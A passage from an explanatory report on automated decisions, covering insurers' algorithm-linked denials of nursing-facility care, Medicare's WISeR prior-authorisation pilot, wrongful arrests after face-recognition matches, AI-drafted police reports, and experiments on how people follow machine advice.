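naviHealth handled half of the requests for skilled nursing facilities and denied 14 per cent of them. Insurers that used their own teams denied 11 per cent, and other contractors denied 9 per cent. When patients appealed against naviHealth's denials, the insurers reversed 97 per cent. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of the denials that its members appealed.

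On average, insurers deny 120 of every 1,000 requests that doctors send for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients appeal about 22 of those denials and win about 21. The other 98 stand because nobody challenged them. Insurers therefore reverse 95 per cent of appealed denials, but only about 17 per cent of all denials.

If each reversal corrected a mistake, the total number of mistakes depends on the 98 denials that nobody looked at again.

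| Share of the 98 unappealed denials that were wrong | Total wrong denials | Share of all 120 denials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 17% |
| Half | 70 | 58% |
| 95% | 114 | 95% |

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests that the true share is below 95 per cent. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal and have no relative to do it for them. The inspector general said that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, but that the data could not show which denials were inappropriate.

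A reversal may not mean that the first reviewer misjudged the evidence she had. AHIP, the insurers' association, says that many denials result from paperwork problems, such as incorrect information from doctors, that doctors can correct on appeal. It also says that care after a hospital stay is known for waste. Some of the 880 approved stays may have been unnecessary, but appeals can't show this because no patient appeals an approval.

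Even so, an overturn rate of 95 per cent is worrying. If the people who decide appeals apply the same criteria as the first reviewers, the two groups should agree fairly often, but at UnitedHealth they almost never did. Missing documents may explain most of the reversals, but in that case patients were waiting, usually in hospital beds, for approvals that the insurer might have given sooner if it had asked for the documents.

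The overturn rate is also a poor guide to how many people a system harms. Of 1,000 requests for inpatient rehabilitation, insurers deny more than 500. If patients appeal a third of those denials and win 43 per cent of the appeals, they reverse more than 70. That is over three times as many as for skilled nursing facilities, even though the overturn rate for rehabilitation is less than half as high.

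### Whether the program caused the denials

The inspector general's study compared denial rates by who handled the requests and did not record whether anyone consulted nH Predict. naviHealth's 14 per cent denial rate therefore does not show that the algorithm led to more denials, although The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth’s $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* summarised the findings as higher denial rates at companies using it. naviHealth may also have received requests for patients who were less ill, or worked for insurers that wanted stricter reviews.

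UnitedHealth's declarations weaken the inference further. They state that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, more than a year before the month the inspector general studied. naviHealth also denied requests for long-term hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation at higher rates than other contractors or insurers. The company says it doesn't use nH Predict for those kinds of care, and the magistrate judge accepted this because the patients had offered no evidence against it. Something else about naviHealth or its clients therefore probably explains at least part of the difference in denial rates.

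This evidence does not clear nH Predict. Lokken's family complains that UnitedHealth ended a stay that had already begun, but the inspector general counted only requests for admission. The Senate's figures cover admissions between 2019 and 2022, when coordinators may still have been using the program for admissions.

UnitedHealth probably has the data for a better test. If its coordinators did stop using the program for admissions in May 2023, an independent researcher could compare how often similar patients were denied just before and after that date. A sudden fall would suggest that the program's estimates had influenced decisions, even though only physicians could issue denials. If the rate stayed the same, the cause of the denials would more likely be naviHealth's staff or instructions.

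### Medicare pays contractors to review care

In January 2026 the government extended prior authorisation in traditional Medicare through a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It began in six states with 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implants that stimulate nerves, and skin substitutes for wounds. Emergency care is exempt. The case for closer checks is strong for skin substitutes because Medicare's average spending per service on them rose from about US$2,300 in 2019 to US$21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

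The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired a technology company for each state. A doctor can ask the company for approval before treating a patient, or treat the patient first and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays. The company uses AI to check the request against Medicare's existing rules. Only a licensed clinician may recommend not paying, but the companies may automate approvals.

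Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care". A UnitedHealth executive has said, "We never deny using AI." Such statements can be true even if software affects which requests are refused. When a program approves the easy requests, it also determines which ones go to a clinician, who may treat the lack of an automatic approval as a bad sign.

Figures from Texas suggest that clinicians did not simply confirm the first result. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62 per cent of requests were approved at first, rising to 84 per cent after a physician's review. This means that about 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first later succeeded. The figures don't show whether the other 16 should have been refused, or how many of the 22 succeeded only because a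 doctor sent more documents.

The contractors earn a share of the spending they prevent. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts that share at up to 25 per cent and reports that CMS's own actuary warned it gave contractors "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". CMS limits this incentive by paying nothing for a denial if the doctor resubmits the request and gets approval within 120 days, and by taking back the fee if an appeal succeeds, as National Law Review explains. Poor quality scores also reduce a contractor's pay, but only by 5 to 10 per cent, according to records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS.

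Resubmissions and appeals can protect patients only if somebody files them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that a doctor can appeal only after she has provided the treatment and billed for it, so she risks never being paid. If she and her patient give up, the contractor keeps its fee. In the nursing-facility example, patients got 17 per cent of all denials overturned. At that rate, a WISeR contractor would keep its fees for the other 83 per cent, including any that were wrong.

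EFF's records show that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. CMS said contractors should answer within 72 hours, but one answer took 83 days. In Ohio, the contractor Innovaccer warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Doctors there still complained in March that patients in pain had waited weeks for an answer. EFF criticises the programme, but many of these details come from CMS's status reports.

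The first measurement of WISeR's effects appeared on 26 October 2026 in JAMA, a medical journal. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before the launch and in the six months after. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that, relative to the trend elsewhere, steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other services that needed approval by 19.5 per cent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not yet need approval. The pilot is therefore the likely cause of the declines. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care had been wasteful or necessary.

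The study can't isolate the effect of AI either. The six states got a new approval requirement, AI tools and contractors with a financial interest in denials all at once, and the other states got none. Some of the fall may have come from doctors who decided that an injection was not worth the paperwork. CMS plans to add more services, and a 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possibilities. If CMS had clinicians review approval requests for some of the new services without AI, researchers could begin to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the approval requirement.

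## Court records of police who relied on software

In the insurance lawsuits, nobody outside the companies can yet say how much the software mattered. Its role is easier to trace in a wrongful arrest that began with a face search, because the search gives police a name they did not have before. Police and courts also use programs that score the danger a known person poses, such as Spain's domestic violence tool and American pretrial risk scores, but a face search comes earlier, when police are still trying to identify the suspect. The search is a form of decision support, and the officer is free to drop the name.

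### How a face search produces a name

An officer starts with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a numerical code called a template, compares it with the templates of stored photographs and scores each comparison for similarity. It then lists the highest-scoring faces, of which there may be dozens or hundreds. FACES, a system that many Florida police forces share, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving-licence photographs, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that Robert Dillon filed against police there.

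At most one person on the list is the culprit. The software looks for the closest faces even when the culprit's photograph is not in the database, and in that case everyone on the list is innocent. Suppose police run 100 searches and each returns a list, but the culprit is in the database for only 50 of them. Even if the software ranked the culprit first in all 50, half of the people at the top of the 100 lists would be innocent.

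A match score measures how alike two templates are, so a "93% match" does not mean a 93 per cent chance that the two photographs show the same person. That chance also depends on whether the culprit is in the database, which the officer usually doesn't know. A bigger database is more likely to include the culprit, but also a stranger who looks like him.

### Robert Dillon and the photo line-up

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, answered a report that a man in a McDonald's had repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, later spent a night in jail over the incident. The following account comes from his complaint, and no court has tested it.

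| Date | What happened | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2023 | An officer photographed the restaurant's screen with his phone | He, or the lead investigator Scott O'Connell, could have obtained the original video |
| 15 December | Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office reported a "93% match" to Dillon | Walters could have rejected the poor image, or sent a warning and the other candidates |
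| 15 December | Dillon told O'Connell by phone that he had never been to the town and had a scar from hairline to nose | O'Connell could have looked for the scar in the video |
| 10 January 2024 | The restaurant's manager picked Dillon from six photographs | O'Connell could have asked how her "regular customer" could live 300 miles away |
| 12 January | A search of licence-plate camera records for 1 to 3 November 2023, the days around the incident, found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county | O'Connell could have dropped Dillon, or at least told the judge |
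| 31 July to 1 August | O'Connell asked prosecutors for a warrant, and a judge signed it | A police supervisor, the prosecutors or the judge could have asked what else linked Dillon to the restaurant |
| 26 August | A deputy from Dillon's own county arrested him | The deputy had a signed warrant and little choice |

The line-up did the most to make a weak lead look strong. Police usually fill a line-up with people who resemble the suspect, so the other five photographs showed men who looked like Dillon. The software had picked Dillon because he looked like the man in the video, so he was probably the closest of the six to the man the manager remembered. She had seen the man several times, which would normally make her a good witness, and she wrote that she was 100 per cent sure. But her choice repeated the software's error, and in the warrant application the software match and her identification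 looked like separate pieces of evidence.

In practice, O'Connell had by far the most authority. According to the complaint, he knew about the plate cameras, the denial and the "regular customer", and left all three out of the application. The judge had the formal authority to refuse the application but lacked these facts. The deputy told Dillon, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest.

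### Angela Lipps and the force that declined to act

In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and forged cards to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo searched for her by running the photograph from a fake identity card through Clearview AI, a commercial face-search service. The software returned a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman in Tennessee, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. The photograph on a forged card may not show the person carrying it, so even a correct match would not have proved who took the money.

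West Fargo's police declined to seek charges because nothing else supported the match, according to a summary of Lipps's lawsuit in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. One of their captains reportedly called face recognition "close to a last-ditch effort". Fargo's police received the same lead and went ahead. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that a Fargo detective compared the bank video with Lipps's driving-licence photograph and social-media accounts. Fargo's detectives also wrongly assumed that West Fargo had run the bank's surveillance pictures through the software, so, as in Dillon's case, they thought they had more confirmation than they did.

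The detective, Lucas Heck, could have checked where Lipps was on the days of the thefts. Fargo's police chief pointed out that the state's attorney had approved the charges and a judge had issued the warrant (KVRR's *Moorhead attorney hired to determine if lawsuit will be filed*). Either of them could also have asked for more evidence. US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025, while she was babysitting. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail and that nobody interviewed her there, though Gulf News reports that part of this time was also for unrelated probation violations. Prosecutors dismissed the charges on 24 December, after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee.

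Lipps sued the city and Heck in September 2026. In their answer, the city and Heck deny that Heck relied on the match alone or presented it as a positive identification, and say any fault belongs to Lipps or to parties the city doesn't control. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, they also admit that Fargo's police had no written policy on face recognition and gave no training in it.

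If Lipps's account of West Fargo is right, two forces had the same match and one did not act on it, so the software did not compel either force to act. West Fargo's policy against relying only on face matches may explain the difference, though Jacksonville Beach's police also had a written policy and it did not protect Dillon.

### What the Kentucky judge held

On 30 August 2024 a man with a false Texas licence tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a clear camera image of him through a face search, which returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a Facebook profile under another name. In the pictures in the court file, Osorio looked little like the suspect except that both were Black men with facial hair, according to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account of the case on the Spanish-language legal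 news site Diario Judicial.

Kilmer swore that he had found the photograph using investigative tools, but did not mention face recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and held him for about two weeks. A grand jury then indicted him, but prosecutors dropped the case in May because he could show he had been at work in Nebraska.

Osorio sued, and Kilmer asked the judge to decide the case in his favour before either side gathered evidence. He argued partly that he had qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already "clearly established". Judge S. Chad Meredith refused on 6 November 2026. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his holding that police may not arrest a person on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". A warrant normally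 defeats a claim of false arrest, unless the officer obtained it by knowingly or recklessly misleading the court and the rest of his statement would not have justified it. Apart from the matching photographs, nothing in Kilmer's statement connected Osorio with the bank.

Kilmer objected that no earlier court had ruled against relying on face recognition alone. Meredith answered that existing decisions barred officers from basing an arrest on unreliable evidence or obtaining one through recklessly false statements. He also thought the case obvious enough to need no precedent. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by, and then tells a court that he used "investigative tools". Meredith accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but he objected to trusting either without question.

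At this stage Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still get immunity if the evidence shows that he did more than run a search. The ruling is also one trial judge's decision and does not bind other courts. Osorio's is the easiest kind of case because he alleges that the detective did nothing to check the match. O'Connell arranged a line-up and Heck compared photographs, so the courts hearing those cases may have to decide whether such steps count as corroboration.

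### The Detroit rule and the police case for leads

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after a false face match and a photo line-up, and held him for about thirty hours. He sued, and the city settled in 2024. Under the settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. They also may not hold a line-up based on a match unless independent evidence links the person to the crime. Indiana has a similar ban on arrests, according to Dillon's complaint, and ID Tech reports that New Jersey's legislature is considering limits on the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

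The rule works because it requires evidence that does not depend on the person's appearance, such as a payment record or phone location data. O'Connell could not have arrested Dillon under it. The rule might not cover Lipps's case, because a detective who compares photographs himself has not held a line-up. But his comparison has the same weakness as a line-up, since the software selected her for her resemblance to the picture. Officers also confirmed matches by eye before the wrongful arrests of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland. A good rule would therefore cover anyone who confirms a match by looking at faces.

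Police value face searches because they can produce a lead when other methods have failed. O'Connell had already searched booking photographs and the local sex-offender register without success. A wrong name does little harm if an officer checks it before acting, and witnesses picked out innocent people long before police had software. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office calls face recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox".

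The office said this in defence of another arrest, that of Jalil Richardson, whom it accused of stealing a car in Jacksonville at a time when he was at work in North Carolina. It added that the victim had picked him from a line-up. But according to Dillon's complaint, that line-up followed an "85% match" and was the only further step the office took, so it was no more independent than Dillon's line-up. The general case for leads is much better than the defence of this arrest. Figures on how often leads turn out to be right would strengthen it, but neither the complaint nor the sheriff's statement includes any.

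If a blurred video is the only evidence of a crime, requiring corroboration may prevent police from arresting a guilty person whom the software matched correctly. They can still investigate him, and an innocent person who lives far away is often easy to rule out.

### Police reports that software drafts

Software can also write the arrest report that a judge reads. Axon's Draft One produces a draft from an officer's body-camera audio and details the officer provides. In Gilbert, Arizona, the officer edits the draft and adds a signed statement that he has reviewed it and believes it matches his recollection, and a supervisor approves it, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official record of an incident and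 influences detention, plea bargains and trial strategy.

If a police report mentions the smell of alcohol or the colour of someone's eyes, which a microphone cannot record, the officer may have said it aloud or typed it in, or the language model may have added a phrase that is common in such reports. Comparing the first draft with the final text would help to show which, but EFF reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep the first draft and that Axon had designed it that way. A defence lawyer could still listen to the recording, but could not tell which sentences the officer had written and which the software had generated.

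This matters when the officer swears to the text. Months later, he may honestly testify that he reviewed a sentence but not remember whether he or the software wrote it. He has full formal authority over the report, but checking every line against the video takes up time that agencies buy the tool to save.

In November 2026, an Arizona judge, court commissioner Daniel Fenzel, released Anthony Quidera because he could not find probable cause (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). A state trooper had reported stopping Quidera at over 100 miles an hour, smelling alcohol on his breath and finding open containers in the car. The report ended with a notice that the trooper had used Truleo, another drafting program, and that the content reflected his own observations. Fenzel wrote that he could not tell whether the trooper or the software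 had written the allegations. Prosecutors later charged Quidera, according to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*. In a second case that November, involving Draft One, Fenzel found probable cause for some charges but gave the report limited weight.

A lawyer for the state police replied that the trooper remains the author and must check each draft against the video (Pereira and Watts, in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*). That makes clear that the trooper must answer for the report, but it doesn't show a judge how much of the report came from the trooper. Fenzel's approach also gives officers a reason not to disclose their use of software when the law doesn't require it, since a trooper who had left out the notice would probably have had no trouble.

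Disclosure laws take away that choice. California and Utah now require police to disclose when they use AI to write a report, The Spokesman-Review reported in July 2026. California's law also requires agencies to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. Keeping the draft is the more useful requirement, because Fenzel had a disclosure but no way to see what the software had contributed.

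### Whether blame stops at the detective

In Reno, Nevada, an officer named Jager testified in January 2026 that he took full responsibility for a wrongful arrest based on face recognition. The man he arrested also alleges a systemic failure, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. In most of these cases, though, the agencies have said someone else was responsible. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, said that liability for Dillon's arrest "rests solely with any officer" who treated the result as probable cause (ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026)). Jacksonville Beach's police said the decision on a warrant belonged solely to the prosecutors. Dillon's lawyer, Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), said there was "blame up the chain" in an interview for WUWF's *AI facial recognition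 tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest*.

O'Connell does not fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone very well, because on the facts alleged he had more power than anyone else to prevent the arrest. He has not borne much of the blame either, since his department promoted him to corporal six weeks after prosecutors dropped the case.

His department is still partly responsible. Its policy told officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination" but did not explain how to make one, so an officer could reasonably have thought that a line-up was enough. Jacksonville's sheriff said publicly that he would throw out of his office anyone who offered a face match as probable cause, but the complaint alleges that he had no rule requiring his staff to include that warning with their results. Police arrested Richardson on the same kind of evidence in March 2026, almost seventeen months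 after prosecutors dropped the charges against Dillon. Thompson's point that competent officials should expect common errors applies to supervisors at least as much as to detectives.

To hold a city liable under federal civil-rights law, a plaintiff must show that a policy, a custom or a failure to train caused the violation. It is not enough that the city employed the officer. Fargo's admission that it had no policy and gave no training helps Lipps, but she must still prove that these gaps led to her arrest.

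The companies that make the software face less blame. Lipps has not sued Clearview. Dillon's lawyers named the Pinellas sheriff in the original *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), but not in the amended version. Lipps notes in her own complaint that vendors warn police not to rely on results without other evidence (Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). The warnings are accurate, but they also let a company own a product while disclaiming responsibility for what happens when people use it, as Nissenbaum described in 1996. A vendor could also make the software reject poor images, or stop it from showing a percentage that officers mistake for a probability. Matthias's theory of unpredictable machines is not needed here, because a search for similar faces will predictably find people who look similar.

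### Wrongful arrests that nobody has counted

In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler count Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman arrested on a Maryland warrant, as the fourteenth person known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false face match. Dillon's lawyers counted fifteen in July 2026. In more than half of those fifteen cases, a witness had picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. By September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, knew of at least sixteen cases, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

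These are minimum figures. Williams was arrested in June 2021, but the arrest became public only in April 2026, so other arrests from the past few years may still be unknown. Officers do not always disclose a search. Kilmer wrote only of "investigative tools", and the ACLU says that police in Cleveland hid their use of a face search when they applied for a warrant in a murder case (ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief*). By the time a defence lawyer sees the file, it may not mention the search, and the case may rest on a car or a confession that police obtained later (Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction*).

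The known victims also had unusually good alibis. Dillon, Lipps, Osorio and Richardson all lived hundreds of miles from the crime, and all but Dillon had work or bank records to prove where they were. An innocent person who lived two streets away and spent the evening alone would find it much harder to clear himself, and might accept a plea bargain without learning that police got his name from software.

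Lawsuits cannot give an error rate, because nobody sues over a correct match or over a wrong one that police discard. If a city settles, the court may never decide which side's account was true. The filings contain little about how many other cases a detective had that week. They also cannot show whether O'Connell would have been just as convinced if an anonymous caller had given him Dillon's name, because that comparison requires an experiment.

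## Controlled experiments on people who decide with a machine's advice

An experiment can provide the comparison that the records of Dillon's arrest lack. A researcher gives some people advice from a machine, gives others the same advice from a person or no advice, and counts how often each group makes mistakes. Participants are nearly always allowed to disagree with the machine, and they usually have the information and time to do so. If many of them still follow bad advice, an official with the same permission, information and time may have less effective authority than she appears to.

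### Simulated flights

Psychologists first studied the problem in aviation. In the 1990s Linda Skitka and colleagues tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator, an experiment Skitka described in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Each student used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marked point. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the map and gauges were always right.

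Of the 100 events, the aid gave no alert for six and recommended the wrong response on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. When the aid was wrong, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They did not think the aid was infallible, guessing on average that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94.

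Students with the aid did better overall than students without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They did much worse on the twelve events where the aid failed, but gained more than they lost on the other 88. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about modern cockpits. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how serious the events were, and the simulator scored a forgotten radio call the same as a missed gauge in the red.

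### Advice from machines and advice from people

Skitka compared students who had an aid with students who had none, so her results don't show whether students would have deferred as much to a human co-pilot. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

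In the first experiment, 605 people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither special deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, though officials may also differ from the public in their training or take more care over how their answers look.

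These findings complicate the usual account, in which people trust computers too much. Even if people follow a machine no more than they follow a person, bad advice from either may mislead them equally. Such a result suggests that replacing the software with a human expert's report would not solve the problem.

Selective adherence also differs from general carelessness. Suppose a score wrongly flags 100 minority claimants and 100 majority claimants. If officials overturn the flags for 40 majority claimants and 20 minority claimants, 60 majority claimants and 80 minority claimants lose their benefit. The officials introduced the discrimination, because the score had wrongly flagged the same number of people in each group.

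John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were. Some first saw an earlier decision on whether the two photographs showed the same person, and were told it came from a computer or from a human. Seeing the decision moved their ratings by about one step on the scale. A human's decision had as much influence as a computer's.

The volunteers told matching from non-matching pairs equally well with and without labels, but the labels changed how much resemblance they required before they treated two faces as the same. A detective who has just read "93% match" may therefore examine the photographs carefully and still accept a weaker likeness than he otherwise would. The results suggest that O'Connell might have been about as convinced if a human examiner had given him Dillon's name, though volunteers in a laboratory are a rough guide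 to detectives. The results also support Detroit's demand for independent evidence.

In some experiments, people's willingness to take advice depended on its source. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites work by Logg and colleagues in which people took advice from algorithms more readily than from other people.

### Risk scores for defendants

Experiments on criminal justice have often found the opposite problem, that people use the advice too little. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes two of them. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found that participants changed their predictions about defendants in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), people who saw a risk score predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than people who did not, but less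 accurately than the score alone.

The score reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, so participants wrongly expected trouble from fewer people in each group. But among high-risk defendants, the score's influence differed by race. An agency that audits only the score would miss this disparity, as it would miss selective adherence, because both arise when people use the score.

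*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) uses the term "algorithm aversion" for the reluctance to use good advice, and notes that it lowers accuracy, as automation bias does. Skitka's students could have caught the aid's mistakes by looking at a gauge, but nobody can look up whether a defendant will come back to court. People who depart from a risk score are therefore partly guessing which of its predictions are wrong.

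A judge deciding bail must weigh the defendant's liberty against the risk, as well as judge that risk accurately. Green and Chen later reported that risk scores can change how people make such decisions, as well as how accurately they predict. Most participants in these laboratory studies were not judges, who know more about defendants and have more to lose from a bad release.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

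In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the product would seem credible, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

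*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose correctly for 82.3 and 45.5 per cent respectively. Experience helped most when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced group misclassified more than half of those mammograms.

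Those radiologists saw only a category, but language models also supply arguments, which a doctor can examine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the models' effect on 44 doctors registered in Pakistan, who had each completed 20 hours of training that covered how to judge AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

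Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. These scores are averages across all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the errors had no effect on scores in the other three, the gap in the flawed cases was about 28 points.

A weakness of the trial is that the comparison group received correct advice. Some of the gap may come from help the doctors did not get, and the rest from judgement they gave up. Separating the two requires a group with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included such a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below it. So at least some people abandon answers they would otherwise have got right.

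*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing those of CORA, a language-model system that retrieves and cites medical sources. The researchers planted no errors in CORA's answers, so any mistakes were its own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

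In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them, a much better result than that of Skitka's students. The result depended heavily on what the doctors thought of CORA's citations. Those who thought that no citation supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions, while those who thought that at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The doctors judged the citations themselves, so some who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read them generously.

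### When a human check reduces errors

Suppose software gets a share e of cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors and wrongly changes a share f of the correct results. After review, the share of wrong results is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than e only if e·c is greater than (1 − e)·f.

If the software errs in 10 per cent of cases (e), it gets 100 of 1,000 wrong. A reviewer who catches 20 per cent of the errors (c) corrects 20 of them, but if she also wrongly changes 5 per cent of the correct results (f), she adds 45 new errors. Her review would raise the total from 100 errors to 125. To break even, she would have to catch 45 per cent of the software's errors, or wrongly change no more than about 2.2 per cent of its correct results.

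The more accurate the software, the more selective the reviewer has to be. At an error rate of 10 per cent, c must be more than nine times f, and at 1 per cent it must be more than 99 times f.

The medical experiments supply rough values for all three quantities, if each doctor's final answer counts as a review of the machine's.

| Reviewer | Software wrong (e) | Errors corrected (c) | Correct results changed (f) | Wrong after review |
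|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Dratsch, inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38.3% |
| Dratsch, moderately experienced | 30% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 35.7% |
| Dratsch, very experienced | 30% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28.7% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology doctors | 12.5% | 33.7% | 10.4% | 17.4% |

Only the very experienced radiologists improved on the machine, and only slightly. The dermatology doctors were wrong 29 per cent of the time on their own and did far better with CORA. But CORA alone would have been wrong in only 12.5 per cent of the decisions, and the doctors' corrections made its answers worse.

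These results don't justify removing the doctors. The boundaries between neighbouring mammogram categories are blurry, so some of the "wrong" changes may be defensible. The dermatology doctors formed their own opinions first, and nobody had asked them to filter a machine's answers. Diagnosing a patient in a consulting room is also harder than answering a multiple-choice question.

The inequality gives every error the same weight, but errors are rarely equally harmful. If correcting a wrong result prevents three times as much harm as a wrong change causes, the reviewer in the worked example prevents more harm than she causes, because her 20 corrections count as 60 against the 45 correct results she changed to wrong ones. An agency can also send her only the doubtful cases. If the software is wrong in 40 per cent of those, she corrects 80 errors and spoils 30 correct results per 1,000 cases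 with the same skill.

A reviewer who can check the facts seldom changes a correct result to a wrong one. For example, an officer who compares a payslip with a fortnight's declared income will rarely make a correct debt wrong, so the review that Robodebt removed was probably very valuable. Accuracy alone is a weaker reason for reviewing predictions of future behaviour.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people who could adjust an algorithm's recommendations were less likely to intervene in the least accurate ones. A reviewer who behaves this way may mostly correct small errors and let the worst ones through.

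### Attempts to make people check

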